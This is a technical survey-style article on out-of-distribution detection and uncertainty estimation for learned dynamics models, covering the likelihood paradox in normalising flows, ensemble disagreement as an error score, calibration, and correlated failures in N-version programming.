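A flow can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on, even though it computes likelihoods exactly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested it on pictures of house numbers. The negative log-likelihood, where lower means more likely, averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for the house numbers. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to photographs.

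Stranger still, these models never generate house numbers. One explanation is the difference between high density and typicality. In a standard Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from it. For $d=3{,}072$, the centre is about $10^{667}$ times as dense as a typical sample, and yet a sample will practically never fall near it, because the region around the centre has almost no volume. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed a test that flags a batch of $M$ inputs when their average likelihood is unusual in either direction:

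$$\left|-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m)-H\right|>\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. It cannot detect foreign inputs whose likelihoods happen to match those of the training data, and its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) offers a different explanation. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the foreign one, $p_\theta$ the model and $H(\cdot)$ entropy. The average log-likelihood of familiar data minus that of foreign data is

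$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\Vert p_\theta)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\Vert p_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

If the foreign images are simple enough, $H(Q)$ is so far below $H(P)$ that the difference is negative even when the model fits its own data well.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) considers volume instead. Imagine a density model for the block that spreads nearly all its probability evenly over speeds from 0 to 1 m/s, where the density is about 1, but puts one millionth of it into a spike at 3 m/s that is only $10^{-8}$ m/s wide. The density in the spike is 100, even though only about one in a million of the model's samples would fall there. Simple images can occupy such thin regions. The paper's method estimates how many directions an input can move in without leaving the high-density region, and flags the input if either its likelihood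 or this number is low. For photographs against house numbers, this raised the flow's AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936. With the datasets reversed, the AUROC stayed at 0.987.

They also cite Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density depends on the coordinates, which applies even to perfect density models and in any number of dimensions. If the block's speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 m/s, every speed in that range has the same density. If engineers record the square of the speed instead, the density at speed $v$ becomes $1/(2v)$, so 0.1 m/s has nine times the density of 0.9 m/s and appears more familiar.

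Many proposed corrections help with the known failures but worsen results in cases that worked before. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares several of them on ten pairs of datasets. The table gives the AUROC for three pairs, with the training data named first. The compression correction adjusts the score for how simple an image is, and the likelihood ratio compares the flow with a second model of background statistics. The method in the last row does not use the flow. It uses only an image's similarity to the closest training image, measured in the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet.

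| Score | Photographs, house numbers | Photographs, faces | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Compression correction | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Typicality | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Similarity in pretrained features | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Kim and Yoon's own method adds more noise to images that are less similar to the training set before the flow scores them. It came close to the result in the last row but did not beat it on these pairs, so most of its success probably comes from the pretrained features. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also reports that flows still do worse than dedicated detectors.

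Likelihood scores will probably work better for models of physical state, which usually have tens of variables rather than thousands. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared a flow with 13 other detectors on 47 datasets of numerical tables. The flow had the best average AUROC, 0.86, and they found almost no reversals like those seen with images. They attribute this to lower dimension and weaker correlation between variables. But a robot's joint angles and velocities can be strongly correlated, so the result may not fully apply to them.

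### When the features lose the difference

Scoring features instead of pixels can fail because of feature collapse. A network trained for one task may discard information that the task doesn't need, and so may encode distant inputs close together. Suppose an encoder outputs the block's speed up to 1 m/s and outputs 1 for anything faster. It loses nothing on the training data, but it gives a block at 3 m/s the same feature as one at 1 m/s, so no density score computed from that feature can distinguish them.

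The usual remedy is to limit how far the encoder $h$ can shrink or stretch distances:

$$K_L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\le K_U\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert .$$

The lower bound prevents collapse. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) enforces it with spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This works in residual networks, whose layers output $x+g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c<1$, the layer cannot shrink them below $1-c$ of their original size. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten layers with $c=0.5$ could shrink a distance a thousandfold. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) offers a simpler alternative, which is to append the raw input to the features.

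In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained one image classifier, using spectral normalisation to regularise its encoder, and then fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class. The feature density separated photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks.

### Why familiar predictions can be wrong

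Even a perfect measure of familiarity would not measure error, because a model can extrapolate correctly and can also be wrong where data are plentiful. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) found that single-network distance and density methods detected out-of-distribution images well but tracked the network's performance poorly as images shifted away from the training data.

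In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a version of the problem specific to dynamics models. They trained a world model on images of a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers around an obstacle. The recordings contained no collisions. They included many states near the obstacle, but the steering commands there varied little because only some were safe. The model therefore learned to respond too weakly to steering. When Yu and colleagues changed the commands, the predicted next state stayed close to the recorded ones, and the nearest-neighbour score stayed below its alarm threshold on average, however large the change.

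The same thing can happen to the block. Suppose the model has learned that an extra push of 0.2 m/s adds only 0.04 m/s to the next speed, when it really adds 0.2. If a detector tolerates shifts of up to 0.05 m/s in the predicted speed, it accepts the push although the prediction is off by 0.16 m/s. Yu and colleagues prove a general condition. Let $d$ now be the distance between a new action and a recorded one. Locally, the true next state moves by at least $md$, the predicted one by at most $L_Fd$, with $m>L_F$. A score that depends on the predicted state, and changes by at most $K$ per unit of it, then accepts the new action despite an error above $E$ whenever

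$$\frac{E+\varepsilon_0}{m-L_F}<d\le\frac{\gamma}{KL_F},$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the model's error at the recorded action and $\gamma$ is the gap between the score there and the threshold. With the block's numbers ($m=1$, $L_F=0.2$, $K=1$, $\gamma=0.05$ and $\varepsilon_0=0$), the detector accepts errors above 0.05 m/s for all extra pushes between 0.0625 and 0.25.

### Planners that stay near the data

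Familiarity can still be useful in planning because it limits the optimiser's ability to exploit model errors. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) credits Boney and colleagues with an early example from 2020, which used a learned energy (a kind of unnormalised density) to steer plans toward likely transitions.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add an autoencoder to DINO-WM, a world model that encodes camera images with a frozen pretrained network. They train the autoencoder on the same latent states as the world model. The planner then minimises

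$$L=L_g+w\sum_i\lVert z_i-\hat z_i\rVert^2,$$

where $L_g$ is the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the goal, $z_i$ is each predicted latent state, $\hat z_i$ is its reconstruction, and $w$ sets the price of novelty. (The squared differences are averages over the latent vector's entries.)

They deliberately used small training sets, with 100 to 1,000 recorded sequences of random actions, and tested the planner on simulated particles, rope and cloth. The novelty penalty reduced the distance between the final arrangement and the goal by 7% for particles, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. These figures use the best of four weights for each task and average only five scenes, so the size of the gain is uncertain. For particles, the smallest weight gave a worse result than no penalty. For rope, the benefit shrank steadily as the weight grew, perhaps because the penalty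 outweighed the goal. The detector also scores only predicted states, so it is vulnerable to the failure that Yu and colleagues describe, in which a model fails to account for an unusual action and predicts a familiar state.

Another approach restricts the candidate actions. In *Back on Track* (2026), the planner samples actions around those of an existing policy, with correlations estimated from recorded behaviour. The planner still exploits model errors, but less than it would without this restriction.

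Yu and colleagues used scores to filter steering commands proposed by a random controller, replacing any command whose score exceeded the threshold with the lowest-scoring alternative. Over 200 simulated trials, the vehicle avoided the obstacle in 60% with nearest-neighbour distance, 91% with a flow-based density and 38% with ensemble disagreement. After they retrained the world model with a penalty for responding too weakly to actions in well-covered regions, the success rates rose to 80%, 96% and 44%. On a real robot, the same change raised the flow-based filter's success from 90% to 100% of 50 trials. Retraining made all three scores more useful in simulation, but the choice of score made a larger difference.

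### A single density model in place of an ensemble

Predictive density models can also replace ensembles before the agent acts, if the agent uses their predicted spread as the uncertainty score. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with fixed datasets. Their single model is autoregressive, which means that it predicts the state variables one after another, each conditional on those before it:

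$$p(s'\mid s,a)=p(s'_1\mid s,a)\prod_{j=2}^{n}p(s'_j\mid s'_1,\dots,s'_{j-1},s,a).$$

The autoregressive model can represent dependencies between variables that an ordinary Gaussian network treats as independent. Benechehab and colleagues trained policies inside this model and inside an ensemble, reducing the reward in proportion to the predicted uncertainty. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 a fully trained one, policies trained in the autoregressive model scored 67, 71 and 64 on three datasets, while those trained in the ensemble scored 14, 29 and 32. On a fourth dataset, recorded from random behaviour, both scored about 32.

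They attribute the difference to calibration. If a model's predicted distributions are right, a tenth of the observed values should fall into each tenth of the distribution. For the ensemble, too many observed values fell near the middle, which suggests that it overestimated its error. When the members already predict the right spread, adding the variance of their means makes the total spread too wide.

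The evidence for giving up ensembles is thin, however. The study covers one robot, Hopper, with three random seeds, and two of the autoregressive model's scores have error margins of about 20 points. MOReL, which relies on ensemble disagreement, scored higher on all four datasets in previously published results, though under somewhat different conditions. Over ten-step rollouts, the autoregressive model was less accurate than an ordinary single network on every dataset where both ran. Hopper also has no randomness, so all of the predicted spread reflects model error. In a noisy environment, some of the spread would come from the noise.

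## How closely does disagreement track real model error?

To test how well a score tracks model error, researchers need to know the true error, even at states that the model generated and the agent never visited. They can measure it by setting a simulator to such a state, applying the action for one step and comparing the result with the model's prediction. Lu and colleagues did this for six scores in 2021, and their comparison remains one of the fullest.

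In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. MOPO, a typical method, trains a policy inside the dynamics model and replaces each reward $r$ with $r-\lambda u$, where $u$ is an uncertainty score and $\lambda$ is a weight. The penalty is meant to keep the policy away from states and actions where the model is wrong, so it helps only if $u$ is high there.

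### Six scores checked against a simulator

Lu and colleagues trained ensembles of seven networks on data from two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The data came from D4RL, a public benchmark whose datasets were collected with policies ranging from random to expert. Both simulators are deterministic, so the entire distance between the predicted and the true next state is model error.

In a transfer test, they trained the ensemble on one policy's data and scored its predictions on data from other policies. They also ran a replay test, which comes closer to how MOPO uses the score. They trained policies inside the model without a penalty, picked those whose returns the model overestimated most, and used them to generate rollouts in the model. The simulator then replayed every imagined state and action for one step. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the true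 error.

| Score | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Maximum aleatoric | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
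| Leave-one-out KL | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

If score and error have a Gaussian relationship, the higher-scoring of two random cases has the larger error about 81% of the time when rho is 0.82 and about 72% of the time when it is 0.61. On HalfCheetah, disagreement was therefore noticeably worse at ranking errors when a policy had exploited the model, which is when the penalty matters most. On Hopper, the ensemble standard deviation did equally well in both tests, and two robots are too few to show which result is typical.

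The maximum aleatoric score did almost as well as the others although it does not measure disagreement, probably because the predicted variance in these noiseless simulators reflects only errors in the mean. The maximum pairwise difference ignores that variance, and its correlations are only 0.02 to 0.04 below those of the ensemble standard deviation, so disagreement alone can provide most of the ranking ability.

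Lu and colleagues attribute the failure of the two likelihood-based scores to their sensitivity to the quality of each network's predicted distribution. They add that the leave-one-out score came from work with much smaller datasets. Both scores also measure disagreement relative to predicted noise, which is another likely reason they failed. If disagreement and predicted noise both double where the error doubles, their ratio stays the same and doesn't reflect the larger error. The geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence has a similar form, but Lu and colleagues did not test it.

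### Catching the worst predictions

Errors within a single rollout came in spikes rather than growing steadily, and the model often returned to accurate predictions after a spike. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well the scores detected large errors, defined as the largest 10%, 5% or 1%.

In detecting the worst 10% of cases, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.90 and an average precision of 0.55. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and average precision is the average of that share as lowering the threshold catches more of the bad cases. A random score would have an average precision of about 0.10. For the worst 1%, the AUROC rose to 0.93, but average precision fell to 0.25 because bad cases were rarer.

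The same score was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its AUROC was 0.79 when the cases to detect were the 10% of imagined states and actions farthest from any recorded one. Large errors and unfamiliar inputs do not always occur together. In one Hopper rollout, the model predicted the next state badly at a point where the inputs closely resembled the training data, but predicted accurately elsewhere when the inputs were far from the data.

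This helps learning because a penalty on distance would keep the policy out of every unfamiliar region, whereas a penalty on disagreement lets it use the regions where the model extrapolates well. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why model-based methods succeed offline. They also give a less favorable explanation for the lower AUROC, feature collapse inside the networks.

### How many networks, and what tuning gains

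Adding networks to the ensemble did not reliably improve how well the scores ranked errors. The best ensemble size depended on the robot, the dataset and the score, and sometimes a larger ensemble improved the ranking but weakened the linear relationship between score and error. Scores that take a maximum also tend to rise as the ensemble grows, so engineers have to retune $\lambda$ whenever they change its size. The ensemble standard deviation and variance changed least with ensemble size.

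Lu and colleagues then used these findings to improve MOPO, which normally uses the maximum aleatoric score and rollouts of at most five steps. MOPO averaged 34.2 over twelve datasets, on the usual scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert). Switching to the ensemble standard deviation, ten networks, 20-step rollouts and an automatic rule for setting $\lambda$ raised the average to 49.0 (43% more), with the same settings on every dataset. Keeping the better of two such setups for each dataset raised it to 57.8 (69% more than MOPO), and an automated search over the score, the number of networks, $\lambda$ and the rollout length raised it to 65.2 (91% more than MOPO).

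The search selected the ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine of the twelve datasets and the maximum aleatoric score on the other three. This is consistent with the correlations, but several settings changed at once, so the gains can't be attributed to better error ranking alone. Choosing the better of two setups also requires running both policies in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

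### Near the training policy and away from it

The correlation between disagreement and model error can be good on average but differ greatly between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured these differences for PreJEPA, a type of world model that predicts how an image's features will change. The ensemble had five predictors that started with different weights and shared one frozen, pretrained image encoder. The task used a simulated running cheetah, and the error was the distance between the predicted features and those of the image that actually followed.

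When the states and actions came from a policy that performed the task, disagreement ranked this error with a rho of 0.678. When they came from random behaviour, rho was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080), so disagreement was of no detectable use. Vakalis then varied the starting situation and the planned actions separately across a grid of sixteen conditions. The ranking got worse as either moved away from the task policy.

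Lu and colleagues' networks did much better on other policies' data. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. For example, one used physical states and the other used image features from a shared encoder. The mix of familiar and unfamiliar states in the test sets may explain part of the gap. If a test set contains both familiar and very unfamiliar states, a score can reach a high rho just by separating the two groups. If every state is unfamiliar, the score has to rank states within that one group, which is harder.

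One remedy is to add a measure of distance from the training data. Vakalis averaged the percentile of the disagreement score with a distance score, giving each equal weight, and this raised rho by 0.024 on PreJEPA. Vakalis then applied the same formula, without refitting, to two other model families: TD-MPC2, which learns from the task's rewards, and LeWorldModel, which learns from video without rewards.

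| Score | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The losses are small, but the 95% intervals exclude zero in both model families, and all three LeWorldModel runs each got worse. Both tests used the cheetah task and the same design, so they are evidence against this fixed formula but not against every correction for distance. Vakalis recommends using disagreement alone by default and retesting any added distance score on each new family. The correlation between disagreement alone and error was almost twice as high in TD-MPC2 as in LeWorldModel, a far larger difference than the correction made.

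### Feature error and the errors that matter

Even a perfect ranking of feature error could miss the error that matters for the task. Vakalis applied the same bursts of motor force in the simulator and in three LeWorldModel checkpoints, from the same starting states, and used a linear readout to recover the cheetah's torso speed from the features. The readout could recover the current speed from real images, but after five imagined steps, the predicted effects of the motor forces on speed were less accurate than predicting no effect.

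The models' predicted features changed in roughly the right direction overall (the cosine between predicted and real change was 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is the same direction). But the predicted change in the part that encoded speed was nearly at right angles to the real change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A score based on overall feature error would have made these predictions look fairly good. It is uncertain how badly the models failed on speed, because the readout explained only 13% to 20% of the variation in speed effects even on real images. Five PreJEPA predictors did not fail as badly, but they were still clearly less accurate than the same readout on real images.

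Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a similar gap in a world model of a pushing task. They trained a small network to read the pushed block's position from the latent state, so they could also measure error in physical units. Disagreement ranked latent error far better than it ranked physical error.

Disagreement is also a poor guide to danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.108 between one-step disagreement and closeness to a collision, measured over about 50,000 states that a robot visited among obstacles. An ensemble can agree fully on a correct prediction of a crash, so this result isn't evidence against disagreement as an error score.

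### The right order but the wrong size

Rank correlation depends only on order. Suppose the block's ensemble has disagreements of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 m/s in three situations, where its errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16 m/s. Rho is 1, but the errors are 10, 20 and 40 times the disagreement. If the factor were always 10, making $\lambda$ ten times larger would correct the penalty. Because the factor varies, no single $\lambda$ is right for all three situations, and one that makes the penalty equal to the smallest error makes it only a quarter of the largest. A score is calibrated if its values match the size of the errors as well as their order.

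Disagreement can rank a model's errors well and still be poorly calibrated, as a model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D shows. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, trained five predictors for the robot and used their disagreement as a reward penalty, citing a strong correlation between disagreement and prediction error. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released model and confirmed the correlation, with a rho of 0.90 over 100-step rollouts.

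Singh then treated the standard deviation of the five predictions as an error bar. If that error bar were calibrated and Gaussian, 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation, but only 4.6% did over the 100 steps. This is partly because the released code feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member, so the members' differences cannot build up along with the error. Even one step ahead, though, before any error could accumulate, only 16% of errors fell within one standard deviation.

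To cover 68% of errors, the error bars would have to be 6.6 times as wide at one step, 31 times as wide over 100 steps and 42 times as wide over 368. Widening them by a single multiplier fitted at one step gave 69% coverage at one step and 27% over 100 steps. The predictors also shared most of their network, which limits how much they can disagree. In Singh's own experiments, five fully separate networks did better but still covered only 50% of errors one step ahead. That test used four trajectories.

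These measurements come from one robot and ten 20-second episodes, and the released model may have been trained on those episodes. Singh trained no policies, so we don't know how much the miscalibration would harm one. Benechehab and colleagues' Hopper ensemble seemed to have the opposite problem, overestimating its errors.

Lu and colleagues' search gives some evidence that the size of the penalties affects the policy, not only their order. The ensemble variance and standard deviation rank errors almost identically, but the variance makes the largest penalties much larger relative to the rest. Using the variance never led to high returns on Hopper but brought significant gains on HalfCheetah.

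### Why correlations over whole rollouts can mislead

Researchers often combine all the time steps of many rollouts into one correlation, which can make disagreement look more informative than it is. Suppose the errors at three successive steps are 1, 3 and 5 cm/s in rollout A of the block and 2, 4 and 6 cm/s in rollout B. The ensemble's disagreement is 2, 4 and 6 cm/s in rollout A and 1, 3 and 5 cm/s in rollout B. At every step, disagreement is higher in the rollout with the smaller error, so a planner that favors low disagreement would choose the less accurate rollout. Yet rho over all six cases is 0.83, because error and disagreement both grow with the step number.

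In Khan and Šiljak's experiments, step number alone ranked physical error as well as disagreement did. When they compared only predictions for the same step, rho between disagreement and error fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by step 15. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Leibe and colleagues (2026) likewise found that disagreement in another kind of image-based model captured local uncertainty but did not reliably reflect the error that accumulates over long rollouts.

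For the four-legged robot, the step number explained very little of the correlation between disagreement and error. Over 368-step rollouts, Singh found a Pearson correlation of 0.61, which fell only to 0.60 after removing a steady trend over the steps. Differences in difficulty between rollouts had a larger influence. The correlation between the average disagreement and average error of whole rollouts was 0.88. When Singh removed the differences between rollouts as well as those between steps, the correlation between disagreement and error fell to 0.42.

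The results of Lu and colleagues' replay test may be somewhat inflated in the same way, since the typical error rose with the step number on nearly every dataset. Their transfer test has no rollouts, so it avoids this problem.

Which correlation matters depends on what the agent does with the score. To choose between plans of equal length, the agent has to compare different rollouts at the same step, and Singh found an average correlation of 0.74 for that comparison. To decide when to cut a rollout short, it has to recognise when that rollout goes wrong. The evidence that the score can help with this is weaker. Over rollouts of 8 or 32 steps, Singh could not distinguish the correlation from zero after both corrections.

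## Why can every member of an ensemble be wrong together?

In Singh's tests on the four-legged robot, the five predictors differed from one another by far less than they differed from the truth. A few lines of algebra explain how that can happen. Let $f$ be the true expected next state for some state and action, $\mu_i$ the prediction of member $i$, and $\bar\mu$ the average of the $M$ predictions. Each member's error has two parts:

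$$\mu_i-f=(\mu_i-\bar\mu)+(\bar\mu-f).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives the average square of each part plus a cross term, which is $2(\bar\mu-f)$ times the average of $\mu_i-\bar\mu$. That average is zero by the definition of $\bar\mu$, so the cross term disappears:

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-f)^2}_{\text{members' average squared error}}=\underbrace{(\bar\mu-f)^2}_{\text{squared error of their mean}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

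If all members make the same error, it goes entirely into the middle term and leaves disagreement unchanged.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, based their case for ensembles on this identity. It implies that the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction is never larger than the average squared error of its members. The improvement equals the disagreement, which can be computed without knowing $f$. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) points out that this form of the identity holds only for squared error and a plain average, but those are the usual choices for dynamics models.

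The identity also makes disagreement a lower bound on the members' average squared error, so if they disagree strongly, some of them must be wrong. Disagreement gives no upper bound on that error, so members that agree can still all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby warned that strongly biased networks implement very similar functions and therefore agree even outside the training set.

### A brake above 2 m/s

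Suppose the block has a brake that engages above 2 m/s. The recorded speeds stop at 1 m/s, so the brake never engages in the data. A straight line fits the recordings perfectly, so the engineers train five members that are all linear in speed. At 3 m/s with no push, the members predict 2.70, 2.71, 2.69, 2.70 and 2.70 m/s. The brake takes off another 0.45 m/s, so the true expected speed is 2.25 m/s.

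The variance of the predictions is 0.00004, the same as the earlier ensemble's at the familiar speed of 0.5 m/s. The squared error of their mean is $0.45^2 = 0.2025$. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 0.02% of the members' average squared error, and the error of the mean is 71 times the standard deviation of the predictions.

The flexible networks in the earlier example gave predictions from 2.3 to 3.1 m/s at this speed, and that disagreement would have raised an alarm. Straight lines were a reasonable choice because they are exactly right at every recorded speed, but choosing them removed the disagreement. A density score would still flag 3 m/s.

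### Where shared errors come from

In the brake example, all five members were trained on recordings without a brake, and none could represent one. Aldomà and colleagues explain that an ensemble's disagreement reflects differences among the hypotheses it contains and can't show that others are missing. More flexible members don't fully solve this. A network built from the common ReLU units, which output zero or a straight line, is a straight line far enough from the data. The slope may differ between members, but nothing in the training data would make any of them bend at 2 m/s.

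Regularisation can produce shared errors even where data are plentiful. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, might pull every member's speed coefficient from 0.90 to 0.85. At 0.5 m/s they would all predict 0.425 m/s instead of 0.45 m/s. Held-out data would reveal this error, but disagreement would not, because the penalty also pulls the members closer together.

When predictors share an encoder, they all lack the information it discards. The encoder described earlier outputs 1 for any speed above 1 m/s, so every predictor would predict about 0.9 m/s for a block moving at 3 m/s. Any additional predictors trained on this encoder's output would also predict about 0.9 m/s.

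Unobserved variables can make every member wrong in a subtler way. Suppose half the recordings come from a dry floor and half from an icy one, and the state contains only speed. At 0.5 m/s, the members learn to predict 0.4725 m/s, the average of the next speeds on the two floors (0.45 and 0.495). That prediction is off by 0.0225 m/s on either floor. Collecting more of the same data brings the members closer to 0.4725 and to one another.

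### The argument that uncertainty estimates are incomplete

In the mixed-floor example, a probabilistic network would treat the difference between the floors as noise and learn a variance of about 0.0006, six times the real noise variance. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) generalise this in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, revised in 2026. They criticise second-order methods, including ensembles, Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which represent uncertainty as a distribution over predictive distributions.

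Their first objection concerns bias. It can arise because the model family doesn't contain the true function, or because limited data and regularisation keep training from finding it. More knowledge could reduce either, so bias belongs to epistemic uncertainty, but the epistemic estimate contains only variance. Where there are training data, the noise estimate absorbs the bias instead. If $\sigma^2$ is the true noise variance, the network's estimate $\hat\sigma^2$ satisfies, on average,

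$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\sigma^2+(f-\hat f)^2,$$

where $\hat f$ is the predicted mean. At 3 m/s there are no data, so training doesn't push the brake error into the noise estimate either.

The second objection is that ensembles miss part of the variance too. Predictions would change if one trained with new random seeds $\gamma$ or collected a new dataset $D$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat f\mid D)\big]}_{\text{seeds}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat f\mid D]\big)}_{\text{data}}.$$

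An ordinary ensemble trains every member on the same dataset. Its disagreement therefore estimates only the seed term, however many members it has.

Jiménez and colleagues used a synthetic curve with one input between 0 and 1 to measure what is missing. The curve oscillates quickly with little noise on the left, and is smooth and noisy on the right. They drew 20 datasets, trained ten networks on each, and used the variance across all 200 networks as a reference. On the left, an ordinary ensemble got the curve wrong and overestimated the noise, yet its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was still low. The table gives averages over the test inputs. Bias is the average deviation from the true curve, not squared.

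| | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference variance (seeds and data) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Disagreement, ordinary ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Disagreement, bootstrapped ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Bias, ordinary ensemble | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Bias, bootstrapped ensemble | 0.125 | 0.085 |

With 100 points, the ordinary ensemble captured about a sixth of the reference variance. Its average squared bias was at least 0.022, three times its disagreement. The bias was also largely uncorrelated with the epistemic estimates, which is a worse problem for a detector than estimates that are merely too small.

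The gap was smaller on records of New York taxi trips. The 1.2 million trips were split into 100 separate datasets, and five networks were trained on each. An ensemble trained on 1% of the data captured about 64% of the total variance and 86% of the seed variance.

### What defenders of ensembles can reply

The synthetic test is harsh because only about 18 of the 100 training points fall in the left 40% of the range, where the curve goes through seven and a half full cycles. Almost any method would fail to learn the curve there from so few points. The ensemble also leaves out data variance, but that probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Seeds accounted for most of the reference variance at nearly every input, so an ensemble that fully captured the seed term should have reached more than half of the total, but this one reached only a sixth.

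A detector can also work without estimating all of the model's error, if the part it measures rises with the part it misses. The two often rise together when data become scarce, which would explain the rank correlations of about 0.8 that Lu and colleagues found on simulated robots. They don't rise together in the brake example, and a high average correlation can hide such cases.

It does not always matter which variance term contains the error. A planner that avoids high total variance will avoid regions where the model's bias has inflated its noise estimate. This works only in regions with training data, because without data the bias cannot inflate the estimate.

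Jiménez and colleagues still recommend using these scores, but as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. They advise checking bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, and combining several methods. However, a lower bound on uncertainty can exceed the actual error. For example, at 3 m/s on a floor without a brake, the flexible ensemble disagreed strongly while its average was exactly right.

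### Independently written programs that failed together

Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The calculated gain in reliability assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before they ran it on a million more.

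Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and eight programs failed together on two of them. Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 tests, including all 37 that another of them failed on.

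Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small program and that their result didn't make N-version programming useless. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises a theory, published by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985, that shared failures occur because some inputs are hard for everyone. The same case study describes a worse arrangement, in which two checks on a satellite catalogue imported the same table of constants, so no input could have made them disagree about a satellite's status. Similarly, if predictors share a frozen encoder, differences between inputs that the encoder discards can't make them disagree.

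Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages didn't remove the overlap. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

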